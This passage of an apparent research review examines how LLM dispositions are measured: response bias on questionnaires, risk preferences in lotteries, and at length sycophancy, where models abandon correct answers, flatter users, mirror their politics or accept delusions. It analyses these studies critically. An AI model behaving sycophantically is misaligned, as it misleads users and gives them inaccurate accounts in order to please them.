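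Meyer and colleagues use the term *response orthogonality* for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. Across their 29 instruments it ranged from zero to one half, the value at which trait and bias separate fully. The models' answers to different items correlated less, on average, on instruments where this proportion was higher, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two measures. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the items correlated at 0.61 on average and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the correlations between items fell to about zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on instruments with few reverse-keyed items or none, but more consistent on balanced ones. For people, the correlation between response orthogonality and the average correlation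 between items was weaker, at −0.41.

The 29 instruments come from 13 questionnaires and tasks, so they are not all independent, and the published interval of −0.98 to −0.90 is probably too narrow, but the correlation is strong enough that this matters little. It stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten conditions that varied whether a model saw its earlier answers, whether the researchers read its answer or its underlying token scores, and whether the scale ran forward or backward. Difficulty with words like "not" doesn't explain the result, because leaving out the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation hardly changed the correlations between forward and reverse means.

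Using temperature zero could make many weak preferences for "agree" over "neutral" look like a strong bias. This is unlikely to explain the pattern, because it was nearly as strong when the researchers read the token scores directly.

Behavioral tasks also showed response bias. In a choice between gambles, an item counts as reverse-keyed if the risky option's label is switched, for example from B to A. A model that prefers risk will then choose A, while a model biased toward the letter B will still choose B. The tasks fell on the same line as the questionnaires, and biases were larger on the risk instruments (0.51 on average) than on the personality scales (0.30).

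There is little evidence for Meyer and colleagues' suggestion that tasks may fare even worse than questionnaires. Only three of the 24 risk instruments in the main analysis were behavioral tasks, all of them choices involving gambles, and most of the instruments behind the figure of 0.51 were questionnaire scales. In one of the tasks, the position of the risky option also depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. If the risky option is B for gains and A for losses, a model that avoids risk with gains and takes risks with losses, as people often do, will choose A every time. It will appear to prefer the letter A, even though it is responding to the content of every gamble.

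### Larger and more recent models

The bias shrank only slightly with size among the open-weight models. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was never statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased, averaging 0.23 on the instruments with both kinds of item, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, which seems too strong. The proprietary models' bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was roughly double it on openness and extraversion. The models compare less well with the "average human", whose bias of 0.09 was calculated by averaging people's answers first, so that one person's leaning toward high numbers cancels another's toward low ones. Averaging removes noise, as Meyer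 and colleagues intended, but it also removes people's real biases, while each model's own bias still counts. Ten proprietary models are also too few to settle the question.

The results also don't show what happens on the risk instruments when models reason at length before answering, because Meyer and colleagues ran those without reasoning. Some evidence comes from factual questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a large multiple-choice knowledge test four times, with the correct answer always in position A, then always in B, C and D. When models answered directly, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced its gap to 1.5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no effect of position in its extended reasoning mode.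 But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step prompting.

A model can work out the answer to a factual question and then look for it among the options. It is less clear what a model could work out about "I like to go to parties". Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many human questionnaire items presuppose a body or a will, so a model may choose the number it usually picks because it has no other basis for answering. If so, their results would be evidence against using these questionnaires on models, but much weaker evidence that models lack dispositions, a conclusion Meyer and colleagues warn against.

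### When all models share a trait

The figure of 81 to 90 percent describes differences between models, so, like an ICC, it would not reflect a trait that all 56 models had to the same degree. This is a serious possibility because developers train their models toward similar goals. It also weakens Meyer and colleagues' argument that a tendency to give socially desirable answers would appear as trait variance, since that would happen only if models differed in the tendency.

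The trait estimates are better evidence of whether models share a strong personality. Meyer and colleagues found that models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. If models shared a strong trait, their estimates would cluster far from the midpoint, for example at high agreeableness and low neuroticism. The finding therefore counts against a strong shared personality, at least as this questionnaire measures it.

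But the clustering has a partly mechanical explanation. On a 1 to 5 scale, no mean can be more than 2 points from the midpoint, so by the equations, the bias and the trait's distance from the midpoint cannot add up to more than 2. A model with a bias of 1.5 can only have a trait estimate between 2.5 and 3.5, however strong its real trait is. This limit hardly affects models with little bias, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A midpoint estimate is also ambiguous, because when θ equals m, keying has no effect in Meyer and colleagues' model, and a respondent with a truly moderate trait gives the same expected answers as one that ignores the content of the items.

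Other tests do find tendencies that models share. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models answered it ten times with random sampling, so the results don't depend on temperature zero. On average they scored below the human mean on all four scales, and their scores varied less than people's do. Paraphrasing the items barely changed the scores (r = 0.99), but the paraphrases kept the direction of every item. A shared reluctance to agree could therefore still have affected the scores on any scale without an equal number of forward and reverse items.

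Their second survey is harder to explain as response bias. It asked 42 questions about human nature, society and reality, and shuffled the labeled options before every call, so a model that always chose the first option would have expressed different opinions from run to run. Of the 119 possible positions, 53 were unanimous, meaning that every model chose them on every run or that no model ever did. This count somewhat overstates the agreement, because it is easier to agree on rejecting an unpopular option. Still, all the models said, for example, that the sociopolitical order is unjust and that people should live in harmony with nature. An analysis of differences between models would miss such shared positions, although these are stated opinions and not conduct.

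A test of models' willingness to act supports the same conclusion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) described a situation, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a particular tool, such as a humidifier, would be wise. They used a fixed rule to score how much each tool would help, from −3 to +3, and estimated a model's threshold, the score above which it becomes more likely than not to approve. A threshold above zero suggests reluctance to act, but it could also come from a preference for the word "No".

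Dong and colleagues therefore also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where "No" means going ahead. A preference for "No" raises the threshold under the original wording and lowers it by the same amount under the reversed wording. Half the sum of the two thresholds thus measures reluctance, and half the difference measures the preference for "No". For example, a model with thresholds of +3.5 and −3.5 has no reluctance, while one with +2 and +1 has a reluctance of 1.5.

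In four of the 16 models tested with reversed questions (three versions of Qwen3.5 and GLM-4-32B), the apparent caution was mostly a preference for answering "No". The other 12 remained reluctant after correcting for this preference. Only the reversed questions distinguish the two groups. Even the remaining reluctance may not extend to other tasks. Across 18 models, the threshold on these questions did not correlate (−0.01) with reluctance to call a software tool on another benchmark, When2Call.

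### Individual judgments without a general trait

If most of the apparent differences in personality are bias, models might differ only in which numbers they tend to choose on a rating scale. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) tested this in *Machine individuality* with a simpler kind of question. They asked ten open-weight models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, to rate words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated over 100,000 words five times each at a temperature of 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings in total.

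Their model splits a rating into four parts in addition to the overall average:

rating = average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term is what the models agree on, for instance that thunder is more exciting than a lullaby. Kriegmair and Wulff call it the "trait", but it is a property of the word, whereas the trait in Meyer and colleagues' work is a property of the model. The model term is a bias that shifts all of one model's ratings up or down. The model × word term is what remains after removing consensus and bias, and the five repetitions make it possible to separate it from noise.

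Suppose model A rates thunder 6 and a lullaby 4 for excitement, and model B rates them 9 and 3. The overall average is 5.5. Thunder averages 2 points above that and the lullaby 2 below, while A's ratings average half a point below it and B's half a point above. We would therefore expect A to rate thunder 5.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 7, but it gave 6, and the 1-point difference is specific to this model and this word.

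Deviations specific to a model and word made up an average of 16.9 percent of the variance across the 14 scales, compared with 32.1 percent for consensus. Bias and noise made up the remaining 51 percent. The share specific to model and word ranged from 4.8 percent for whether a word is positive or negative to 34.0 percent for whether it is masculine or feminine. In data simulated without any such effect, this share never exceeded 0.033 percent.

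The method can also mistake a habit of giving extreme ratings for individuality. In the example, Model B may have no special opinion about thunder and may simply use more of the scale than A does. The model term captures only a uniform shift, so the effect of this habit ends up in the model × word term.

A further test makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, and then from other models' deviations. If models differed only in how far they stretched the scale, their deviations would all follow the consensus ratings in the same pattern, and other models' deviations would predict about as well as the model's own. Instead, a model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' did, depending on the model. These ratios show that the deviations are distinctive,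 but they don't measure how accurate the predictions are.

This is good evidence that models differ in ways that response bias doesn't explain, but it doesn't show that any of them is cautious or has any other trait in the usual sense. To count as cautious, a model would have to deviate in the same direction across many situations, for instance by judging them more dangerous than other models do. The word-rating results require only that a model deviates in its own way and that its deviations on different scales are related. A model that rates thunder as unusually masculine and lullabies as unusually funny could be recognizable from its ratings without having a tendency that anyone could name or use to predict its next decision.

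The method would also remove some general traits if they existed. A model that treated everything as morally significant would give most words high morality ratings, and the analysis would count this as bias. There is no reverse-keyed morality scale on which such a model would give low ratings, so the analysis could not distinguish the trait from a tendency to give high ratings. Only the scale for positive and negative words has such a safeguard, because models rated how positive and how negative each word was in separate prompts, and Kriegmair and Wulff subtracted one rating from the other. They leave open whether the individual differences persist when words appear in context, and whether those differences predict a model's behavior.

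## Sycophancy across different tests

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it gives up a correct sum because the user disagrees, and also if it flatters the user's poetry. A model that does one may not do the other, but a low score on a test of one can look like evidence about both. In May 2026, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition of the term. Of these papers, 44 studied models that openly side with a user's error on a question with a checkable answer, and 30 studied open agreement with a user's opinions. Only 12 studied open praise of the user's abilities or work, and one studied subtler ways of deferring to the user's competence. A claim that one model is less sycophantic than another is therefore usually based on tests with factual questions.

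Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3 percent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Most counted open flattery as sycophancy, but they disagreed about whether softened criticism and a deferential tone qualify.

### Five behaviors with the same name

The arithmetic and family examples below are based on published tests, and the others are hypothetical.

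| Behavior | Example prompt | Sycophantic response |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | "No, 18 − 12 is 5", after the model has answered 6 | Agrees that it is 5 |
| Siding with the user in a dispute | "I'm 15, and my mom went out for drinks without making dinner. Was I wrong to get mad?" | Supports the teenager, but supports the mother when she describes the same evening |
| Praising the user | "I wrote this poem in five minutes. Is it any good?" | Calls an ordinary poem brilliant |
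| Accepting a false or delusional premise | "My neighbor's cat is sending me coded messages. How should I reply?" | Suggests a reply |
| Mirroring the user's views | "I'm a lifelong socialist. Can you explain the new tax bill?" | Explains the bill as a socialist would, and as a conservative would to a conservative |

These behaviors depend on different knowledge and skills. A model can give up a correct answer only if it had one, and it can mirror a user's politics only if it knows or can guess them. Two models with the same inclination to please could therefore score differently because one is better at arithmetic or at guessing how people vote.

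### Syco-bench's four tests

Syco-bench gives the same models four tests. Picking Sides measures how much a model favors the user over a friend in an argument, and Mirroring measures how much its position depends on the user's. Attribution Bias compares how the model treats an idea when it belongs to the user and when it belongs to someone else. Delusion Acceptance measures how far the model plays along with delusional statements.

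Models differed substantially on each test, but syco-bench describes the relationships between the tests across models as "generally weak". It suggests that either each test captures a fairly independent part of sycophancy or some of the tests don't fit the concept well.

The design of the tests somewhat supports the second explanation. Picking Sides, Mirroring and Attribution Bias all compare how a model responds to one person or position with how it responds to another, but Delusion Acceptance does not. A model that is generous about everyone's ideas would show no attribution bias, but it might go along with every delusion. Its scores on the two tests would then conflict even if generosity were its only relevant disposition.

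### SycEval and ELEPHANT

Ye and colleagues illustrate the confusion with two benchmarks: SycEval ranks Gemini, Google's family of models, as the most sycophantic, and ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. But the benchmarks tested different versions of Gemini, so their results are not good evidence that a model can be sycophantic in one way and not in another.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini-1.5-Pro, GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model on 500 algebra questions and 500 medical questions. After a model answered, they argued for a different answer in four increasingly strong rebuttals. In the first they only said the model was wrong, and in the later ones they added a claim of authority, a justification, and finally a citation with an abstract. Gemini changed its answer in 62.5 percent of cases, Claude in 57.4 percent and GPT-4o in 56.7 percent.

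*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test that asks models for personal advice. It scores whether a model comforts the user without criticism, hedges its advice, avoids recommending real action, or accepts the assumptions in the question. It also uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and counts how often a model clears someone whom the forum blamed. Of the eight models tested, Gemini-1.5-Flash was the least sycophantic overall, though two Mistral models offered less emotional comfort.

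They concluded that results from earlier tests do not carry over to social sycophancy. That doesn't follow from the Gemini comparison, because the model changed along with the test. A model's rank also depends on which models it is compared with, and those differed between the two tests. Differences between versions can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored eight Gemini variants from 1 to 5 for sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but sycophancy was sharply worse in the 2.5 generation between them.

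The scoring of SycEval is a further problem. Fanous and colleagues argued for the correct answer whenever the model had started with a wrong one, and they counted any change of answer as sycophantic. About three quarters of the changes they counted were therefore corrections. If we count only correct answers that became wrong, the order changes:

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | All changes |
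|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 53.2% | 9.3% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 39.1% | 18.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 14.4% | 56.7% |

Gemini now comes last, as it did on ELEPHANT, so the contradiction disappears. But Gemini-1.5-Pro may not have kept its correct answers most reliably, because the percentages are shares of all usable responses, and a model that starts with fewer correct answers has fewer to abandon. Models also abandoned correct answers much more often in medicine than in algebra, and only 23 percent of Gemini's changed answers came from medicine, compared with about 45 percent for each of the other two models. A fair comparison would calculate, for each subject, the share of a model's initially correct answers that it abandoned.

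GPT-5 also seems to do well on one test and poorly on another. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 and o3 both scored over 86 points in simulated conversations with an impressionable user, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4 (higher scores are safer). Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. But most models affirm users often on ELEPHANT, so a model could do the same and still be among the best on both tests. In Cheng and colleagues' results, models accepted the user's assumptions in 90 percent of answers to open-ended questions, compared with 60 percent for people. GPT-5's results show that a model can do well on delusions and still be sycophantic in other ways, but they don't show that models rank differently on the two tests.

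### The same model through two interfaces

Developers usually use a model through an application programming interface (API), while most of the public uses a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters or memory. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared these two kinds of access for ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave each model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum that had blamed the poster, and scored the responses for validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing. They also used 1,000 disputes told once from each side, and counted a model as morally sycophantic if it cleared both narrators.

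ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic overall on their websites than through their APIs. ChatGPT's rate, pooled over the four measures, was 81.6 percent on the website and 63.6 percent through the API. DeepSeek's rate was lower on the website, at 60.5 percent compared with 68.3 percent through the API, because of the two-sided disputes. It cleared both narrators in 43.0 percent of disputes on the website and 82.3 percent through the API. But it softened its criticism slightly more on the website. Changing the interface therefore moved two forms of sycophancy in opposite directions within one model, which is hard to explain if a single inclination to please controls both.

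Klem and Peters ran each website prompt three times, and 15 of the 16 comparisons between interfaces led to the same conclusion in every run, so random variation is unlikely to explain the results. Individual answers were less consistent. The three runs agreed 91.4 percent of the time in the two-sided disputes but only 66.5 percent of the time on whether the model had softened its criticism.

However, response bias could explain part of DeepSeek's result. In the disputes, the model had to reply with one of two verdicts, "at fault" or "not at fault". A model that always replied "not at fault" would clear both narrators and score 100 percent, even if its verdict did not depend on who was asking. DeepSeek may have favored that verdict more strongly through the API. Describing the same disputes in the third person would help test this, since a model that is merely lenient would still reply "not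 at fault".

Klem and Peters don't identify which feature of the website made DeepSeek more consistent there than on the other interface. They suggest that the difference may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but the model on both interfaces comes from the same Chinese company, so its origin alone can't explain the difference.

The effect of the interface also depends on what researchers measure. Klem and Peters describe an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues in which GPT-4o showed more overt praise and sycophancy through the API than in ChatGPT (1.98 compared with 1.66 on an intensity scale). GPT-5 showed almost no difference between the two.

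### Two weeks of a user's history

A chat history is specific to one user, unlike a company's instructions, which many users share. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a GPT-4.1 Mini chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, giving them no history, a synthetic conversation, the student's real conversation, or a memory profile (a short summary of what a chatbot has learned about its user). They counted a model as sycophantic if its advice didn't point to any wrongdoing by the user.

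Memory profiles raised this kind of sycophancy by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile, but its sycophancy rose by 25 percent with the full conversation and by 15 percent even with a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user. GPT-5.1's sycophancy did not change significantly with either kind of user history. A test without any history would therefore miss differences that depend on how a chatbot stores information about a user.

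Jain and colleagues measured mirroring separately by having the students rate how well political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini reflected their own views. Mirroring increased only when the model could infer those views. Claude inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 45 percent of students, and GPT-4.1 Mini for 71 percent. Ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale when the inference was accurate.

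Even a conversation about nothing in particular can make some models more agreeable, while mirroring a user's views depends on information about the user. This difference could come from ability instead of disposition. A model disposed to match every user's politics would still score low on mirroring if it guessed those politics badly.

### Direct questions and debates

How a user brings up a disagreement can also have a large effect. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, the death penalty and vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 played three users in separate five-turn conversations: one who supported the claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided. In the direct version, it kept asking for the model's opinion and pressed harder each time. In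 the debate version, it argued its case without ever asking for an opinion. Nogueira and colleagues called a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent.

The median model was sycophantic on 50 percent of topics when questioned directly and on 79 percent in debate. Nogueira and colleagues describe debate as producing two to three times as much sycophancy, but these medians differ by a factor of only 1.6. When asked directly about decriminalizing abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 said that there were substantial arguments on several sides. By the fourth turn of a debate with a supporter, it said it would stop playing devil's advocate.

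Models rarely stayed neutral, even under direct questioning. Each of the nine large models gave balanced answers to all three users, or opposed whichever side the user took, on at most 5.3 percent of topics combined. In debate, models mainly shifted from taking their own position to taking the user's. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, held a steady position on 21.1 percent of topics when asked directly and on 2.6 percent in debate.

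The two versions still ranked the models fairly similarly. The rank correlation across the 13 models, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.60. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least sycophantic in both (5.3 and 7.9 percent), and Mistral Large 3 was high in both (78.9 and 89.5 percent). Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from 21.1 to 86.8 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick, which rose from 34.2 to 94.7 percent. Without these two models, the correlation is about 0.92, but removing the worst-fitting models after seeing the results will always raise a correlation.

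Those two models gave the most inconsistent answers under direct questioning, and Llama also refused to take part in 29.8 percent of its direct conversations. Nogueira and colleagues' rule doesn't count a model as sycophantic if it agrees with the supporter but refuses to answer the opponent, so some of the apparent independence under direct questioning may have been reluctance to answer.

Similar overall rates can also hide changes on individual topics. Haiku's overall sycophancy rate hardly changed between the two versions, but its behavior fell into a different category on 28 of the 38 topics.

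Some of the movement in debates may also be reasonable. The simulated user offered facts, data and examples from other countries, and a model given only one side of a hard question has some reason to move toward it. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Atwell and colleagues to count movement as sycophancy only when it exceeds how far a rational reasoner would move on the same evidence. That standard is hard to set for the death penalty but easier for vaccines, and several models also moved toward opponents of the scientific consensus.

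### Separate directions inside the model

All of this evidence comes from what models write. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate causes inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for responses that showed a behavior and subtracted the average for responses that didn't. They could then add the result, called a direction, to the activations while the model was producing an answer, a technique known as steering. If adding the direction makes the behavior more common, it has some causal influence on that behavior.

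"Sycophancy Is Not One Thing" found separate directions in models' activations for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. It used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that agreement with a false claim could not be put down to ignorance. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, and changed the other two behaviors by at most 1.0. Steering toward praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the other behaviors by at most 0.4. The behaviors separated less cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering toward praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

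The angles between the directions also suggest that these behaviors have separate causes. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the direction for praise and the direction for either true or false agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers (0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The model therefore treats agreeing with a claim it can identify as false differently from agreeing with a true one, even though both responses repeat what the user said.

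The result for praise is less convincing than the one for agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues created examples of praise by inserting compliments into responses, and varied the compliments independently of whether the user was right. The direction they found for praise may represent the wording of compliments more than an inclination to flatter. They also note that the realistic tests they used to check their findings mostly concern agreement and do not test praise directly.

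Agreement and praise can still reflect a shared disposition across models even if they have separate causes inside each model. People can move their arms independently, but those with a strong left arm usually have a strong right one too, because they have trained both. Similarly, if developers reward agreement and praise together, some models will show high levels of both, even if researchers can easily change one without the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had steered "sycophancy" as a whole, and explain that one broad direction can overlap with several narrower ones.

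### Several dispositions or poor measures of one

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the best evidence for a single disposition. People rated chatbot conversations on eight items, which formed three groups (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement). Correlations between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, and a general factor accounted for about 70 percent of the variance in total scores. But these are correlations between ratings of conversations, not between models' scores on different tests. The conversations came from one chatbot high in sycophancy and another low in it, and that difference alone would make the items correlate. Raters who found a chatbot irritating may also have rated it higher on every item.

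On the other side, DeepSeek's opposite shifts, the different triggers for agreement and mirroring, and the steering results all suggest that one model's sycophantic behaviors have partly separate causes. The evidence about differences between models is much weaker. The Gemini reversal doesn't hold up, and syco-bench's weak correlations could come from noisy tests. In general,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

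Here a test's reliability means how repeatable its scores are. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.20. If each has a reliability of 0.25, the true correlation is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, so the tests measure nearly the same thing, but poorly. If each has a reliability of 0.90, the true correlation is only about 0.22, and longer tests won't raise the observed correlation much.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving the same model versions at least two tests of each form of sycophancy, such as two tests of praise and two of giving up correct answers, and repeating each test with new questions. If sycophancy is several dispositions, the two praise tests should agree with each other much better than with the tests of giving up correct answers, even after correction for noise. If it is one disposition, correction should remove that gap. If the two praise tests still disagree after correction,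 the scores reflect particular sets of prompts rather than one disposition or several.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Praise* that excessive praise is far more common in social and interpretive subjects than in objective reasoning. A praise test built on algebra might find so little excessive praise in any model that its scores couldn't correlate with those of any other test.

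The tests would also need third-person versions to detect general leniency, neutral questions to test the model's knowledge, and a separate measure of how well it infers users' views. Otherwise, scores on two tests could correlate because leniency affects both, or fail to correlate because only one test requires knowledge.

Such a study would also need many more models than most of these studies used. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to almost 0.9. Even with 80 models, if the measured correlation is 0.20, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.40.

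## Risk-taking across lotteries and practical decisions

Suppose someone can either take a certain 50 dollars or toss a coin for 100 dollars or nothing. The toss has an expected value, or average payoff, of 50 dollars. A risk-averse person would accept less than that, perhaps 40 dollars, to avoid the toss. A risk-neutral person considers only the expected value, and a risk-seeking person would turn down 60 dollars for the chance to toss.

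A single choice of a sure 50 dollars over a gamble with the same expected value doesn't prove that someone is risk-averse. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two and may take the money just to settle the matter. Someone else may have misread the odds. A language model may favor the letter that labels the sure option, a bias that Meyer and colleagues found on their 24 risk instruments.

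The second 50 dollars may also be worth less to a person than the first. If the value of money equals the square root of the amount, 100 dollars is worth 10 units and 50 dollars about 7.1. A coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing then averages 5 units, the value of 25 dollars. This person would prefer any sure amount above 25 dollars to the toss, even without disliking chance itself.

A series of choices can rule out some of these explanations. A researcher can raise the sure amount step by step and record where the person switches from the toss to the money. The sure amount at that point is the certainty equivalent, and the expected value minus this amount is the risk premium. Someone who has misunderstood the question may switch back and forth, and swapping the option labels exposes a preference for a particular letter. But the switching point is lower both for someone who dislikes chance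 and for someone who values each extra dollar less than the last, so the series can't separate these two explanations.

### Lotteries for tokens

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) applied this method to nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In the simplest version, a model chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The tokens had no use outside the game.

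The sure amount rose one token at a time, so any estimated certainty equivalent between about 9.5 and 10.5 is compatible with risk neutrality. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10 the options have equal expected value, so it could choose either. If it always takes the sure amount there, the estimate is about 9.5, and if it always gambles, about 10.5.

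When the models played for themselves, eight of the nine had certainty equivalents within this range, and Opus 5 was slightly below it at 9.10. Mikaelson and colleagues then asked the models to decide on behalf of a person. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76, taking it from looking risk-neutral to being the most cautious of the nine. GLM-5.2's fell from 9.50 to 8.34, and Opus 5's from 9.10 to 7.98.

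Llama 4 Maverick also appeared to become more cautious when playing for a person instead of itself. Its score fell from 10.44 to 9.58, which the study counts as a reliable effect of the beneficiary, but both values are in the neutral range. Llama may have changed only how it broke ties, gambling for itself and taking the sure amount for a person.

Some models also became more cautious when told that the final number of tokens would determine how many processor cores a model received, how strongly its later responses were steered toward helpfulness, or how much money a person received. Of 42 valid comparisons with the plain game, 20 showed a statistically reliable shift, and 18 of those were toward the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change in any condition.

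A separate experiment tested wording and format on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Opus 5. It included 68 variants of the prompt, such as a change from "50% chance" to "5 in 10 times" or a remark that it was Tuesday. The first three models hardly moved. Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens even after the researchers set aside the most extreme fifth of the variants. It varied by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures are measures of spread, so they show the opposite.)

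Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the larger one. Among full-size OpenAI models, the certainty equivalent moved toward risk neutrality, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Earlier models were also closer to neutral when the format made the calculation easier, for example when they could reason before answering. Choosing by expected value is risk-neutral, and the calculation gives the same result however the question is phrased, so this explanation fits both the shift toward neutrality and the stability. If it is right, stable answers to a lottery need not reflect a general attitude to risk.

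### Larger stakes and a different prompt

The same study offered six of the models gambles in dollars, with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. The table compares the results with those of the token game and gives premiums as approximate percentages of the expected value.

| Model | Certainty equivalent, tokens for itself | Certainty equivalent, tokens for a person | Premium at 10 dollars | Premium at 10 million dollars |
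|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | under 4% either way | under 4% either way |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | under 4% either way | under 4% either way |

Of these six models, Opus 5 is the most cautious with tokens and Sonnet 5 is the most cautious with dollars. Sonnet 5 looked risk-neutral in the token game, but at the highest dollar stakes it would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average.

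Larger sums can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet was already giving up about 10 percent at 10 dollars. The dollar prompt also differed in asking models to accept or reject a sure amount and in stating the gamble's expected value. Sonnet stayed close to risk-neutral in a third experiment, which used bare numerical gambles worth up to 200 dollars or tokens on average. The wording of the dollar prompt may therefore matter more than the currency.

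The model's greater caution at higher stakes is easier to interpret, since the prompt stayed the same. It could still reflect each extra dollar being worth less, rather than a growing dislike of chance. The cause may not matter to someone deciding how much money to entrust to a model, because either way a trial with a thousand dollars would understate how cautious the model becomes with a million.

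### Choosing between portfolios

Economists usually try to summarize such choices with a few numbers that predict new ones. Buchanan and Foster (July 2026) did this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* for 12 models that answered without reasoning first. The models chose between two investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. They had to reply with a single token, A or B.

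The researchers assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β measures risk aversion. A second number, κ, measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice:

log-odds of choosing X over Y = κ(V<sub>X</sub> − V<sub>Y</sub>)

The researchers could read the token scores behind these odds directly for the seven open-weight models, but mostly estimated the odds from repeated answers for the five proprietary ones. They also presented the choices with the two portfolios swapped, to correct for any preference the models had for one position.

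All 12 models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30, and a safer one has an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10. Under the formula, the two are equally attractive at β = 5/875, or about 0.0057, so Qwen should prefer the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. But their estimated κ values are only 0.311 and 0.098. At a temperature of 1, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio about 67 percent of the time and Ministral about 38 percent, so it is hard to detect the nearly fourfold difference in their risk aversion from any one answer.

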